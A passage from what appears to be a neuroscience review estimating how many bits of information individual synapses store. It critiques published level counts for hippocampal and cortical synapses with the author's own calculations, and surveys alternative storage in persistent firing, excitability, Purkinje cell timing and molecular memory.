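The group has also counted levels in the dentate gyrus, the part of the hippocampus where most signals from the cortex arrive. For *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses* (2018), Bromer, Bartol and colleagues implanted electrodes in two adult rats and let them recover for two weeks. They then induced LTP on one side of the brain with 50 rapid bursts of pulses and used the other side as a control. The response on the stimulated side grew by 34% in one rat and 48% in the other. The researchers preserved the brains 30 minutes after the bursts began. They then measured 209 spines from the control side and 188 from the stimulated side, without knowing which side each spine came from.

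The stimulated side had more small spines and more large ones, while the total synaptic area per micrometre of dendrite stayed the same. The range of sizes widened from 73-fold to 236-fold, and the median CV of the pairs fell from 0.46 to 0.26. By the 2015 formula, the count rose from 6.5 levels (2.7 bits) to 12.9 (3.7 bits), still far below the count for CA1. Bromer and colleagues conclude that capacity differs between regions and that experience can change it.

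The wider range would have raised the count only to 8.3 levels if the CV had stayed at 0.46 (own calculation). The rest of the increase depends on the fall in CV, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.42) and was based on ten control pairs and eight from the stimulated side. The range is also uncertain because it depends on only the smallest and largest spines in each group.

In a follow-up, *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) used the binning method to reanalyse the same two rats and to analyse two others whose brains they had preserved two hours after stimulation. The count rose from 5 levels (2.0 bits) to 10 (3.0 bits) at 30 minutes, and from 6 (2.1 bits) to 8 (2.7 bits) at two hours. The results for individual animals are less uniform.

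| Rat | Time after stimulation | Median CV of pairs, control side → LTP side | Levels | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 0.65 → 0.31 | 5 → 11 | 2.0 → 3.1 |
| 2 | 30 minutes | 0.71 → 0.76 | 4 → 5 | 1.8 → 1.9 |
| 3 | 2 hours | 0.44 → 0.42 | 6 → 8 | 2.2 → 2.7 |
| 4 | 2 hours | 0.63 → 0.38 | 5 → 9 | 1.9 → 2.9 |

Nearly all of the gain at 30 minutes comes from one rat. The count went up in all four rats, but if LTP had no effect, all four counts would still move in the same direction, up or down, one time in eight (own calculation). As before, the CVs did not differ significantly (p = 0.16). Samavat and colleagues also dropped the lowest CV from each control group as an outlier, which can raise the control CV and so widen the gap between control and LTP, but cannot narrow it. These data give fairly good support to the claim that LTP makes spine sizes more varied, but not to the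 claim that it makes the brain set them more precisely.

### Running the formula on synapses that do not match

If a level count measures stored information, it should fall to nothing when paired synapses match no better than strangers. The 127 pairs on different dendrites in the 2015 data allow a test of this. Their median CV was 0.39, and their sizes had no detectable relation to each other. With the same 60-fold range, the formula gives

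N = ln 60 / ln(1 + 2 × 0.39 × 1.015) = 4.094 / 0.583 = 7.0

or 2.8 bits (own calculation). So more than half of the 4.7 bits would remain if one synapse revealed nothing at all about its partner. The close matching of the real pairs accounts for the difference, 1.9 bits.

With the definition of CV that Bartol and colleagues used, the CV of two positive sizes is their difference divided by their sum, which cannot exceed 1. Even at a CV of 1, the largest possible mismatch, the formula gives 3.7 levels, or 1.9 bits, for a 60-fold range (own calculation). The formula would therefore rule out a binary synapse in any tissue whose spines vary this much in size, whatever the cause of the variation.

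On the control side of the dentate gyrus, for example, paired synapses had a median CV of 0.46, and so did random pairs of spines from the same tissue. Bromer and colleagues still report 2.7 bits per synapse and conclude that synapses in both regions are clearly not two-state machines. On the stimulated side, random pairs had a CV of 0.47, which would give 8 levels, or 3.0 bits, even though these pairs share no history (own calculation).

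Bromer and colleagues discuss two possible explanations for the poor matching. The dentate gyrus may set its synapses imprecisely, or its paired synapses may share less history than those in CA1. Neurons in the dentate gyrus fire rarely, and their spikes travel back into the dendrites weakly, so the two synapses of a pair may experience rather different activity in the receiving neuron. In that case, the pairs don't closely repeat the same experiment, and their mismatch can't show how many strength levels the synapses have.

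### Variety of sizes and stored information

Binning has the same weakness. Suppose every synapse took one of 24 sizes at random, regardless of the animal's experiences. The entropy of the sizes would be 4.6 bits per synapse, but nobody could learn anything about the animal's past from them. Entropy measures how varied the sizes are, which sets only an upper limit on how much they could record. The result also depends on the width of the bins.

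Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, collected published spine measurements from several mammals, including humans, and calculated the entropy of their distributions. They found 2 to 3 bits per spine for volume and surface area, and 4 to 5 for spine length. In most brain regions, the entropy of volume and area was close to the maximum possible for their average size, though the cerebellum was the main exception. In human hippocampus, the distributions of spine length and head diameter looked similar from age 2 to 71.

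Karbowski and Urban use "information" to mean entropy, and they conclude that spine sizes are almost as random as they could be, given their average. Sizes could be that random in an efficient store or in pure noise. Karbowski and Urban had no paired synapses to tell these apart, and they had to assume a smallest meaningful difference in size. Their human figures therefore can't confirm the rat ones, even though the numbers are similar. The pair-based counts by Bartol, Bromer, Samavat and their colleagues all come from the hippocampus of a few male rats.

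A measure of stored information has to relate the synapses to something outside them. Mutual information does this by measuring how many bits knowing one quantity gives about another. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2024) applies it to simulated networks, where the researchers know which patterns the connections are supposed to hold, and calculates how much the connection strengths reveal about a pattern. In one set of simulations, the information in a group of connections grew roughly as the number of connections to the power 1.1, so 16 connections held about 21 times as much as one (own calculation).

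Nobody has such a list of patterns for a rat, but each paired synapse can serve as a rough record of its partner's history. Shannon's formula for bell-curve noise then gives an estimate. Samavat and colleagues report that the volumes of all the spines in the CA1 block have a CV of about 1.05. If the logarithms of the volumes follow a bell curve, their variance is 0.74. The corrected noise CV of 0.17 corresponds to a variance of 0.030. The total variance is about 25 times the noise variance, so the limit is ½ log₂ 25, or 2.3 bits per synapse (own calculation). The bell-curve assumption fits the data reasonably well. It predicts a median CV of 0.39 for random pairs, which matches what Bartol and colleagues measured for synapses on different dendrites. The method also correctly gives zero bits for pairs that match no better than random ones.

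The estimate is rough because it rests on so few pairs, and moving the CV by one standard error either way gives a range of 1.8 to 3.0 bits. The estimate also counts everything the two synapses have in common as stored information, including any effect of a shared chemical environment. Even so, a CA1 synapse appears to hold more than one bit about its history, probably about half the published figure.

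Recovering an actual memory from the anatomy would be a more direct demonstration. *Connectomic traces of Hebbian plasticity in the entorhinal-hippocampal system* (2025), a journal club page from the Carboncopies Foundation, describes a challenge to decode a non-trivial memory from a static map of synaptic connections. Success would show that at least some differences between synapses carry recoverable content, which counting sizes cannot show.

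### The case for treating 4.7 bits as a minimum

Bartol and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound. The difference they measured between paired spines includes errors in reconstructing the tissue, so the brain must set sizes at least as precisely as the data show, and better measurements could only reveal more levels. This is why their paper's title includes the phrase "upper bound" on variability. However, the measurement error they could check was about 1%, and removing it would lower the CV only from 0.083 to 0.082 (own calculation). Other reconstruction errors, such as uneven slice thickness, might matter more.

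A better reason to think synapses are more precise than they appear is that the two synapses in a pair don't have identical histories. One may be older than the other, and each fails to release transmitter at different moments. Some of the mismatch in their sizes may therefore reflect real differences in what they went through, but the analysis counts all of it as noise.

Both arguments are about how precisely the brain sets a synapse. Neither shows that the stored information is at least 4.7 bits, because that figure includes the 2.8 bits that the formula gives for unrelated synapses.

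Synapses may also store information in features other than the size of the spine head. Samavat and colleagues mention biochemical and structural changes on other timescales. One candidate in the 2015 data is the width of the neck that joins the spine to the dendrite. Neck width did not correlate significantly with head volume across the whole population, but it matched closely within pairs, with a shared variance of 70%. It therefore seems to be controlled separately from head volume. If it affects how the synapse works, a synapse could hold a second graded value that none of these counts include.

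## Separating stored differences from random variation

Synapses can vary widely in strength even when only part of that variation stores information. Suppose experience sets a synapse's strength to either 1 or 4, and random processes then multiply it by a factor between a third and three. An anatomist who measured many such synapses would find strengths throughout the range from about 0.3 to 12 and might count a dozen levels. But each synapse would store at most one bit, and often less, because a synapse measuring 2 could have started at either setting.

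Paired synapses help separate stored differences from random variation, because only the effects of their shared history should match. The 26-level count came from 17 hippocampal pairs, which were too few to show whether the shared part of their size takes two values or many.

### Two classes of synapse in mouse visual cortex

Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, examined 160 pairs. They used electron microscope images of a 250 by 140 by 90 micrometre block of visual cortex from one young male mouse. Their software detected 3.2 million synapses in the block, but most of the axons came from cell bodies outside it, so the researchers could not tell which type of neuron the axons belonged to. They therefore concentrated on 334 neurons of a single type, the pyramidal cells of layers 2 and 3, in the upper part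 of the cortex. These neurons formed 1,960 synapses with one another, including the 160 pairs.

Earlier studies of cortex had found that spine sizes roughly follow a single bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The size distribution of the 1,960 synapses had an extra bulge at the large end, and two overlapping bell curves fitted it far better than one (p < 10⁻³⁹). About 77% of the synapses belonged to a small class centred on a spine head volume of 0.038 cubic micrometres, and the other 23% to a large class centred on 0.17. Both classes were wide, with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of about 1.7. In this description, a synapse's size has a binary part, its class, and a graded part, its distance from the centre of that class.

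A better fit doesn't prove there are two kinds of synapse, because two bell curves can approximate almost any lopsided distribution with a single peak. Dorkenwald and colleagues therefore tested whether the sizes of the 320 paired synapses had two separate peaks. They did, but only on a logarithmic scale, and the evidence was modest (p = 0.0425). One reviewer objected that statistics alone can't establish a biological basis for the classes, and that doing so would require an experiment that intervened in the tissue. In their published reply, Dorkenwald and colleagues agreed to tone down the biological interpretation.

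The pairs give stronger evidence about what the classes record. In the best-fitting model, both synapses were small in 49.0% of pairs, both were large in 33.3%, and one was small and the other large in 17.7%. The correlation between the binary parts was 0.637. The graded parts had no detectable correlation, so knowing that one synapse was unusually big for its class didn't help predict whether its partner was too.

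This result could be partly an artefact, since the model treats the graded parts as independent and so tends to assign any resemblance within a pair to the classes. Dorkenwald and colleagues also put each pair into its most likely classes, subtracted the class averages and found no correlation in what was left. With 160 pairs, they could have missed a correlation of up to about 0.15, but that would add only about 0.1 bits per synapse (own calculation, assuming bell curves).

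The binary parts of two synapses were correlated only when the synapses shared both neurons. The correlation was negligible for synapses that shared only the sending neuron (−0.11) or only the receiving neuron (−0.06). The synapses did not have to be close together. Pairs more than 46.5 micrometres apart had a correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for closer pairs, so a chemical spreading between neighbouring spines is unlikely to be the main cause.

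Dorkenwald and colleagues offer two explanations for the classes. Activity might flip a switch inside each synapse, as the electrical recordings of sudden jumps suggest. Or synapses might be graded, with learning pushing most of them to the top or bottom of their range. The researchers tentatively prefer the switch because they don't see how, under the second explanation, the classes would match so well within pairs while the graded parts remained unrelated.

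When Dorkenwald and colleagues added synapses from axons of unknown origin, which brought in other cell types, they no longer found two peaks in synapse size or a strong correlation within pairs. They suggest that each type of connection has its own distribution of sizes, and that pooling the types blurs the peaks together. Pooling could explain the missing peaks but not the weaker correlation. Both synapses in a pair come from the same axon and therefore the same cell type, so pooling types with different average sizes should strengthen the correlation. Pairs in at least some of the other connection types must therefore match less closely even when analyzed separately. Dorkenwald and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that the pattern may vary between classes of synapse. Their two-class finding therefore can't be extended to the whole cortex, let alone the whole brain.

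### How many bits a pair has in common

The joint frequencies show how much one synapse's class reveals about its partner's. In total, 57.9% of the paired synapses were small. If the two members of a pair were unrelated, both would be small in 0.579², or 33.5%, of pairs. Mutual information compares each observed frequency with the one expected by chance:

I = Σ observed × log₂(observed / expected)

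| Classes in the pair | Observed | Expected if unrelated | Contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both small | 0.490 | 0.335 | +0.27 |
| One small, one large | 0.177 | 0.488 | −0.26 |
| Both large | 0.333 | 0.178 | +0.30 |
| Total | | | 0.31 |

The two synapses therefore have about 0.31 bits in common (own calculation). This understates how much information each one holds about their shared history, because both are imperfect copies. If that history sets a single binary state, and each synapse copies it with an independent 9.8% chance of error in either direction, then exactly one of the two is wrong in 2 × 0.098 × 0.902 = 17.7% of pairs, which matches the observed share of mixed pairs. A synapse's class has an entropy of 0.98 bits, and under this model the errors remove 0.46, leaving about 0.52 bits of information about the common state in each synapse (own calculation).

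The estimate is rough. The same calculation gives 0.21 bits in common for the closer pairs and 0.44 for the more distant ones. It also uses the fitted model's classes, which nobody can observe directly. The classes overlap in size, so a process that read only a spine's size would sometimes get its class wrong and recover less information.

Paired synapses are also unusual. About 89% of the connections between these neurons consisted of a single synapse, and only about 19% of those synapses were large, compared with 36% of the paired ones. With this more uneven split and the same error rate, a single synapse would hold about 0.24 bits of information about its history (own calculation). That figure is especially uncertain because it assumes that small synapses are mistaken for large ones as often as the reverse, which would mean that about half of the large synapses are errors.

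Neither figure is an upper limit on what a synapse stores, because the method detects only what the two members of a pair have in common. Suppose each synapse also recorded which of its neighbours had been active at the same time. Two synapses on different branches would have different neighbours and end up at different sizes. That difference would be stored information, but the calculation would treat it as noise.

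The figures could also be too high as measures of memory. Two neurons might form large synapses with each other because of how they developed, before either took part in any learning. The resemblance between those synapses would then be specific to that pair of neurons but would not record an experience.

### The hippocampus and the cortex on one scale

The hippocampal data don't fall into two classes, so comparing the two regions requires a measure that works for continuous sizes. If the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, the correlation r between paired synapses is the fraction of the variation that comes from their common history. The two synapses then share −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits of information, and each holds ½ log₂(1/(1 − r)) bits about that history.

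Bartol and colleagues found median CVs of 0.083 within hippocampal pairs and 0.39 between synapses on different dendrites. These values imply a correlation of about 0.96 between the logarithms of paired sizes (own calculation). For the mouse pairs, Dorkenwald and colleagues report a correlation of 0.418 between whole sizes. This is lower than the 0.637 for the binary parts because whole sizes also include the graded parts, which are unrelated within pairs.

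Dvorkin and Ziv (2016) made a third comparison in *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling*, using published measurements from another block of mouse cortex. They found 124 pairings of synapses that joined the same axon to the same dendrite. The area of the postsynaptic density, a patch of proteins on the receiving side of the synapse, had a correlation of only 0.23 between paired synapses.

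| Tissue | Pairs | Correlation | Bits in common | Bits per synapse about shared history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat hippocampus, Bartol and colleagues | 17 | 0.96 (inferred) | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Mouse visual cortex, one cell type, Dorkenwald and colleagues | 160 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Mouse cortex, same dendrite, Dvorkin and Ziv | 124 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

The bit figures are this report's own calculations. They are approximate for the cortex, where the synapse sizes in one data set form two classes and the correlation in the other may not have been calculated on a logarithmic scale. Even so, a hippocampal synapse appears to hold several times as much information about its shared history as a cortical one.

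Distance could explain part of this gap. The hippocampal pairs lay within a few micrometres of each other on one dendrite, while half of the pairs that Dorkenwald and colleagues studied were more than 46.5 micrometres apart. But the pairs in the third row also shared a dendrite, and they matched worst. Matching may simply vary by brain region, as it seems to within the hippocampus, where pairs in the dentate gyrus matched poorly.

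The hippocampal figure may also be too high. Dvorkin and Ziv describe the same 17 pairs of spines as differing about twofold in volume on average, but the median pair differed by only about 17%. Both figures can be correct if a few pairs matched badly, in which case a bell curve fitted to the median makes the pairs look more alike than they are. If a twofold difference were typical, each hippocampal synapse would hold less than one bit about its history (own calculation).

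### Could the graded part be stored information?

Thomas Bartol, the lead author of the hippocampal study, reviewed the mouse paper, *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*. In his public review, he argued that highly precise learning could also produce the graded part of the variation in size. Every synapse has its own history of activity, and a population with a continuous range of histories would have a continuous range of sizes. Bartol suggested that the two classes might instead come from influences such as the thickness of the dendrite, the distance from the cell body, or signals that fail to pass a branch point.

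Dorkenwald and colleagues replied by distinguishing more clearly between the two kinds of pair. The two synapses in their pairs often sat on different branches, so they could have had different local histories. In their final paper, they accept that activity confined to one part of a neuron might produce the graded part of the variation. They still think much of it probably comes from spontaneous fluctuation, because models of how single spines fluctuate over time can account for much of the variation across a population.

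Bartol's alternative explanation for the classes is less convincing. The thickness of a dendrite or its distance from the cell body would affect every synapse at that location, whichever axon it came from, so neither would explain why two distant synapses match only when they share both neurons. His point about the graded part is harder to dismiss, because the lack of a correlation between distant synapses doesn't prove that each one is random. But the weak match between cortical synapses on the same dendrite counts against his point, since those synapses should also have had similar local histories. Bartol and colleagues had cited a mouse cortex reconstruction, apparently the same one, as further evidence of precision because the match within pairs was statistically significant, but a statistically significant match can still be weak.

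A newer approach is to watch living spines change shape. In *Signatures of Hebbian plasticity in the nanoscale morphodynamics of cortical spines*, Soltanipour, Nagel and colleagues (2026) report that the continual remodelling of spines shows signs of Hebbian plasticity, which is change driven by the joint activity of the two connected neurons. They reason that changes which strongly affect synaptic strength should alter a spine's head and neck together. If they are right, some of the variation in shape that looks random in a single snapshot may record activity.

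A larger sample of pairs would also help. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes the main data set from MICrONS, the project that also released the smaller block Dorkenwald and colleagues used. The main data set contains more than 200,000 cells and 0.5 billion synapses, about 150 times as many synapses as the smaller block. Researchers could use it to test whether other cell types have two classes of synapse, and whether neighbouring pairs of a known type also share a graded part.

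No published analysis of the larger data set appears to have repeated the test. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* uses the data to study which neurons connect, and shows that those with similar responses to videos tend to do so. *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity* adds up the sizes of all the synapses in each connection, which hides any difference between the two synapses in a pair. Bodor, Schneider-Mizell and colleagues (2025), in *The synaptic architecture of layer 5 thick tufted excitatory neurons*, study a single cell type, the kind of restriction that revealed the two classes in the smaller block.

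### Synapses that change without activity

If random processes produce part of the variation, synapses should keep changing size when neurons are silent. Yasumatsu and colleagues tested this in 2008 by giving slices of hippocampus drugs that block the channels and receptors through which activity normally changes a synapse. The spines continued to grow and shrink. *Intrinsic Spine Dynamics Are Critical for Recurrent Network Learning* reports that the typical change over one day was 20% of the spine's volume plus 0.01 cubic micrometres. A spine of 0.1 cubic micrometres would change by about 0.03 cubic micrometres, or 30%. In a random walk, the typical change grows with the square root of time, so the change over four days would be twice the change over one day.

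Dvorkin and Ziv compared spontaneous changes in synapse size with those that depend on activity. They grew rat cortical neurons in a dish and attached a fluorescent label to a protein in the postsynaptic density, so brighter spots meant larger synapses. They photographed the synapses every half hour or hour for two days and checked whether synapses from the same axon grew and shrank together more than synapses from different axons did.

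In Dvorkin and Ziv's first experiment, the changes had an average correlation of 0.17 for synapses with the same axon and 0.06 for those with different axons. Neurons in a dish tend to fire in network-wide bursts, which could have made all the histories similar. Dvorkin and Ziv therefore grew neurons in two compartments joined by narrow channels and looked at synapses whose axons had crossed between them. For synapses that shared both an axon and a dendrite, the correlation rose to 0.34.

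Imperfect measurement would keep the correlation below 1 even if two synapses changed in perfect unison. To find the highest value their equipment could detect, Dvorkin and Ziv varied the brightness of the laser so that all the spots appeared to change together, and measured a correlation of 0.78. They then divided the changes in size as follows:

- specific activity history: (0.34 − 0.06) / 0.78 = 36%
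- processes affecting the whole neuron or dendrite: 0.06 / 0.78 = 8%
- spontaneous changes at each synapse: (0.78 − 0.34) / 0.78 = 56%

They round these to 40%, 10% and 50%, and describe the 40% due to specific history as a maximum. That figure combines the highest correlation for synapses with the same axon and the lowest for synapses with different axons, taken from different experiments. In the experiment that gave 0.34 for synapses with the same axon, synapses with different axons had a correlation of 0.18. Using both values from that experiment would lower the share due to specific history to 21% (own calculation) and leave the spontaneous share at 56%.

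Blocking all activity reduced the changes in synapse size but did not stop them. Over two days, the gap between a synapse's largest and smallest size averaged 37% of its mean size in active networks and about 23% in silent ones. This experiment doesn't fully isolate spontaneous change, because neurons respond to prolonged silence by enlarging their synapses. Cultures also lack the chemical signals that may regulate when a living brain learns, so activity might have more control over synapse size in the brain than in a culture.

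Spines also fluctuate in living animals. *In Vivo Volume Dynamics of Dendritic Spines in the Neocortex* reports that spines in mouse visual cortex changed size within ten minutes. Preserved tissue imaged twice, two days apart, showed no such fluctuations, so measurement error can't be the whole explanation. *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change* lists a study of adult mouse auditory cortex in which more than 70% of spines changed size by more than half over 20 days. The random walk measured in slices would predict about 68% for a spine of 0.1 cubic micrometres (own calculation), although learning could also have changed spines in the living animals.

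### How long a fine gradation could last

Drift of this size would quickly blur finely spaced levels. In the 26-level count, neighbouring levels differ by 17% in volume, which is less than the typical change in a day. The table starts from the 2.3 bits that a hippocampal synapse appears to hold about its history, then applies the drift measured in slices. It assumes normal distributions, drift that reaches 30% after one day and grows with the square root of time, and no process that restores a synapse's original size.

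| Time since the size was set | Bits left per synapse (own calculation) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 |
| 1 day | 1.4 |
| 1 week | 0.5 |
| 1 month | 0.2 |

The hippocampal pairs suggest that synapse sizes are more stable than this in the living brain. At the same rate of drift, two spines that started out identical in size would differ as much as the measured pairs after about eight hours (own calculation). Unless every pair had been reset within the previous few hours, either drift is slower in a living adult hippocampus than in a slice, or something counteracts it. *Long-Term Relationships between Synaptic Tenacity, Synaptic Remodeling, and Network Activity* reports that large synapses in cultured neurons tend to shrink and small ones tend to grow. That tendency would not be enough, because it keeps the overall range of sizes stable but pulls every synapse towards the middle, erasing the information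 stored in each one.

A switch could keep its information for longer if molecules inside the synapse maintained its class and kept pulling its size back towards the centre of that class. The size could then fluctuate from day to day without the synapse losing its bit, which Dorkenwald and colleagues propose as one reason why synapses look so unstable under the microscope. If size alone separated two classes whose centres differ fourfold, the same drift would put about 18% of synapses on the wrong side of the midpoint after a week (own calculation). To test the proposal, researchers would have to follow the same synapses for weeks and see whether small ones that grow, and large ones that shrink, tend to return to the size range of their original class.

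## Looking for graded storage outside synaptic strength

If synaptic strengths drift as much as they seem to, the brain may store some of what it learns in other places. Researchers have suggested firing rates, membrane properties, molecules inside the neuron, the wiring between neurons and the protein filaments that give a neuron its shape. Any of these can count towards capacity only if the stored value outlasts the event that set it and different events leave different values.

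### Neurons that keep firing at a set rate

In 2002, Egorov and colleagues found that some neurons in slices of rat entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, kept firing at a steady rate after a stimulus ended. They bathed the slices in carbachol, a drug that imitates the transmitter acetylcholine, and blocked fast synaptic transmission, so other neurons could not have sustained the activity. Major and Tank (2004) describe the results in *Persistent neural activity*. A 0.3-second pulse of current could raise a neuron's firing rate, and a pulse of the opposite sign lasting about 5 seconds could lower it again. One neuron fired stably at 5.9, 6.7, 7.3, 8.4, 9, 9.5, 10 and 10.2 spikes per second. The highest number of stable rates documented in one neuron was about 12, which would be 3.6 bits if all were equally likely (own calculation).

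The neuron keeps itself firing through a feedback loop. Spikes let calcium in, the calcium opens channels that admit more positive charge, and this current triggers further spikes. Nobody has identified the channels. Egorov, Schumacher and colleagues (2019), in *TRPC channels are not required for graded persistent activity in entorhinal cortex*, ruled out the leading candidates by recording from mice that lacked them. In mice without three of the candidate proteins, all eight neurons they tested still held a constant firing rate for up to five minutes.

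Neurons in the hippocampus seem less stable. In *Intrinsic persistent firing in CA1 encodes elapsed time across behaviorally relevant scales*, Zomorodi, Knauer and colleagues (2025) gave 98 CA1 neurons a two-second pulse under similar conditions. 31 neurons stopped firing or became too strongly charged to spike. A constant rate was not the best fit for any of the other 67. In 32 of them, the rate fell exponentially, with time constants from 1.1 to 49.3 seconds. At a time constant of 10 seconds, 95% of the difference between a high and a low starting rate is gone after half a minute (own calculation, assuming both decay to the same final rate). Zomorodi and colleagues regard the decay as useful, because a rate that falls predictably indicates how long ago something happened.

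It is also unclear how much single neurons sustain graded firing on their own in a living animal. Goldfish have neurons whose steady firing holds the eyes in position, with a different rate for each angle. When experimenters injected current into these neurons in awake fish, the change in firing rate did not persist after the pulse, which suggests that a network maintains the rate. Major and Tank put the typical duration of persistent activity at hundreds of milliseconds to tens of seconds, which is long enough to keep something in mind but too short to store a memory for years.

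### Neurons that fire more easily

A neuron can also change its excitability, or how readily it fires for a given input. *Preverbal trauma as a history-dependent response architecture*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly activated neurons in mouse visual cortex. Afterwards, the same injected current produced more spikes. The synapses between the neurons changed only modestly, and pairs without a detectable connection did not gain one, so the neurons' own membranes had changed.

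These changes often fade. The same review reports that excitability rose only temporarily in rats or mice learning to tell odours apart. *Early changes in the properties of CA3 engram cells* (2025) notes that when animals learned to blink after a signal, more than half of the neurons in hippocampal area CA3 became more excitable within an hour, but the effect declined after several days. The paper reports no such rise in mice three hours after they learned to fear a place. An engram is the physical trace of a memory, and engram cells are neurons that researchers tag because they were active during learning. *Threat intensity shapes cortical engram architecture supporting remote memory retrieval* (2026) reports that tagged neurons in the prefrontal cortex were also no more excitable than their neighbours, either after 6 to 7 days or after 28 to 31 days.

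Comparing averages would miss a code in which learning made some neurons more excitable and others less. But even a perfect code of this kind would add only one value per neuron. Excitability more plausibly influences which neurons take part in a memory, or how easily they learn afterward.

### A neuron that learns an interval

The best evidence that a neuron can itself store a graded value comes from Purkinje cells, the neurons that carry the output of the cerebellar cortex. If a signal repeatedly comes a fixed time before a threat to an animal's eye, the animal learns to blink at the right moment. Purkinje cells normally fire about 40 to 80 spikes per second, which holds back the neurons that drive the blink. After training, the signal makes the Purkinje cells pause, and the learned interval determines when the pause starts and ends.

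Most theories put the timing upstream of the Purkinje cell. In these theories, other neurons respond to the signal with different delays, and learning alters the synapses of those that are active when the threat arrives. In *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (2014), Johansson and colleagues bypassed those neurons in ferrets by sending evenly spaced electrical pulses through the parallel fibres, the axons that synapse on the Purkinje cell. They stimulated the climbing fibre, which normally signals the threat, at a fixed interval after the first pulse. The Purkinje cells learned this interval even though the evenly spaced pulses contained no information about it.

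*Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* (Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues, 2022) analysed 22 cells trained this way and 106 that had learned from pulses to the forepaw. For five of the 22, the interval was 200 milliseconds but the pulses continued for 800. These cells resumed firing long before the pulses stopped, so the end of the input could not have triggered this firing. Earlier experiments had shown that blocking the mGluR7 receptor with a drug abolishes the pause, while blocking GABA, the transmitter of the nearby inhibitory neurons, does not.

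The end of the pause varied from trial to trial with a median CV of 0.22. Animals can learn intervals from about 0.1 to 2 seconds. If all intervals in that range are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, a single pause gives about 2 bits of information on the interval the cell learned (own calculation, assuming bell-curve errors with the same CV throughout). The stored value may be more precise, because the pause's start and end times were nearly uncorrelated. Gallistel and colleagues explain this as two separate readings of the same stored value. If they are right, much of the noise arises in the reading. The recordings followed training for up to four hours, so they don't show how long a cell would keep the interval without further training.

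Several colleagues and reviewers suggested to Gallistel's group that the pulses might also travel backwards along the parallel fibres and reach the Purkinje cell by another route that adds useful delays. The group replies that this would excite neurons called Golgi cells, which inhibit the source of the parallel fibres, not the Purkinje cell itself. *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time*, a 2026 review, still includes the rival theory, listing delayed activity in networks of granule and Golgi cells alongside Purkinje pauses as mechanisms of timing.

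Even if the Purkinje cell does store the interval, it may do so at its synapses. Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues (2021) propose such a model in *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses*. About 200,000 parallel fibres contact each Purkinje cell, so storing one interval per cell would add negligible capacity, while storing one per synapse would give each of those synapses a second graded value besides its strength.

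### Gallistel's case for molecular memory

Gallistel draws a much broader conclusion from the Purkinje experiments, that the brain stores quantities in molecules inside neurons. Animals learn durations and calculate with them. For example, how quickly they learn that a signal predicts an event depends on the ratio between the signal-to-event interval and the average interval between events. To compute this ratio, the brain needs each duration in a form that a later process can read, which requires a code linking durations to physical states. Gallistel and colleagues argue that strengthening a synapse only redirects the flow of signals and encodes no fact, so it stores no information in Shannon's sense.

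The last step is wrong as a claim about Shannon information. Suppose eight neurons respond to a signal with eight different delays, and learning strengthens the synapse of whichever neuron is active when the threat arrives. Anyone who could see which synapse had been strengthened would know which of the eight delays was correct, so the synapses hold three bits. Gallistel may still be right that the brain could not easily calculate with a duration stored this way, but that is an objection to the format, and a capacity estimate depends only on the number of bits.

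Another argument for storage in molecules rather than synapses is that synaptic proteins are short-lived. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (2019) gives most of them a half-life of two to five days, but adds that a memory can outlast the individual molecules that store it. A synapse could copy its state into each new set of proteins. A memory molecule elsewhere in the cell would need the same kind of upkeep unless it were unusually stable, as DNA is.

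Experiments have produced evidence for both sides. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, a 2026 review, cites work on rodents in which a fear memory could be reinstated after chemical treatment had undone the strengthening of the relevant synapses. This is evidence against storage in synaptic strength, but it doesn't show that the memory is stored inside the cell, because the pattern of connections might have survived the treatment. On the other side, *Synaptic potentiation of engram cells is necessary and sufficient* (2025) reports that synapses onto neurons in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, strengthened when mice learned to fear a place and stayed strong for at least seven days. Training that extinguished the fear reversed the strengthening, and retraining restored it in the same group of neurons. *The Synaptic Theory of Memory* (2018) tries to reconcile the two views. It accepts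 that learning needs molecular changes throughout the neuron but maintains that they take effect at the synapse.

Learning leaves durable marks inside the nucleus. *Memory encoding reprograms neuronal transcriptional responses via durable chromatin remodeling* (2026) compared engram cells with other neurons 7 and 28 days after learning, and found that the two differed mainly in how their genes responded when the animal recalled the memory. Each sample pooled cells from four mice, so the study could detect a change common to many engram cells but not a particular fact stored in one of them. Even *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* (2016), which finds the case against synapses convincing, says there is no coherent alternative yet. The 2026 review still lists validating a mechanism as a key challenge for the molecular model.

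### Voltages that travel down the axon

The recordings from rat cerebellum suggested that the weak voltages that change how much transmitter a spike releases pass too quickly to count as storage. Two 2006 studies, one by Alle and Geiger in the hippocampus and one by Shu and colleagues, showed that such voltages can spread from the dendrites and cell body into the axon. According to *Axonal Computations*, the axon does not regenerate them, so they matter most at terminals near the cell body. *Dynamic Factors for Transmitter Release at Small Presynaptic Boutons* reports that they travel hundreds of micrometres.

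The voltages can affect release in more than one way. Zbili and Debanne (2019), in *Past and Future of Analog-Digital Modulation of Synaptic Transmission*, review evidence that they change release by altering the height and width of the spike. *Analogue signaling of somatodendritic synaptic activity to axon enhances GABA release* (2023) reports that in young neurons of the cerebellum, brief fluctuations of about 10 millivolts, similar to those from ordinary synaptic input, increased release without changing the spike's shape. The fluctuations caused no release on their own.

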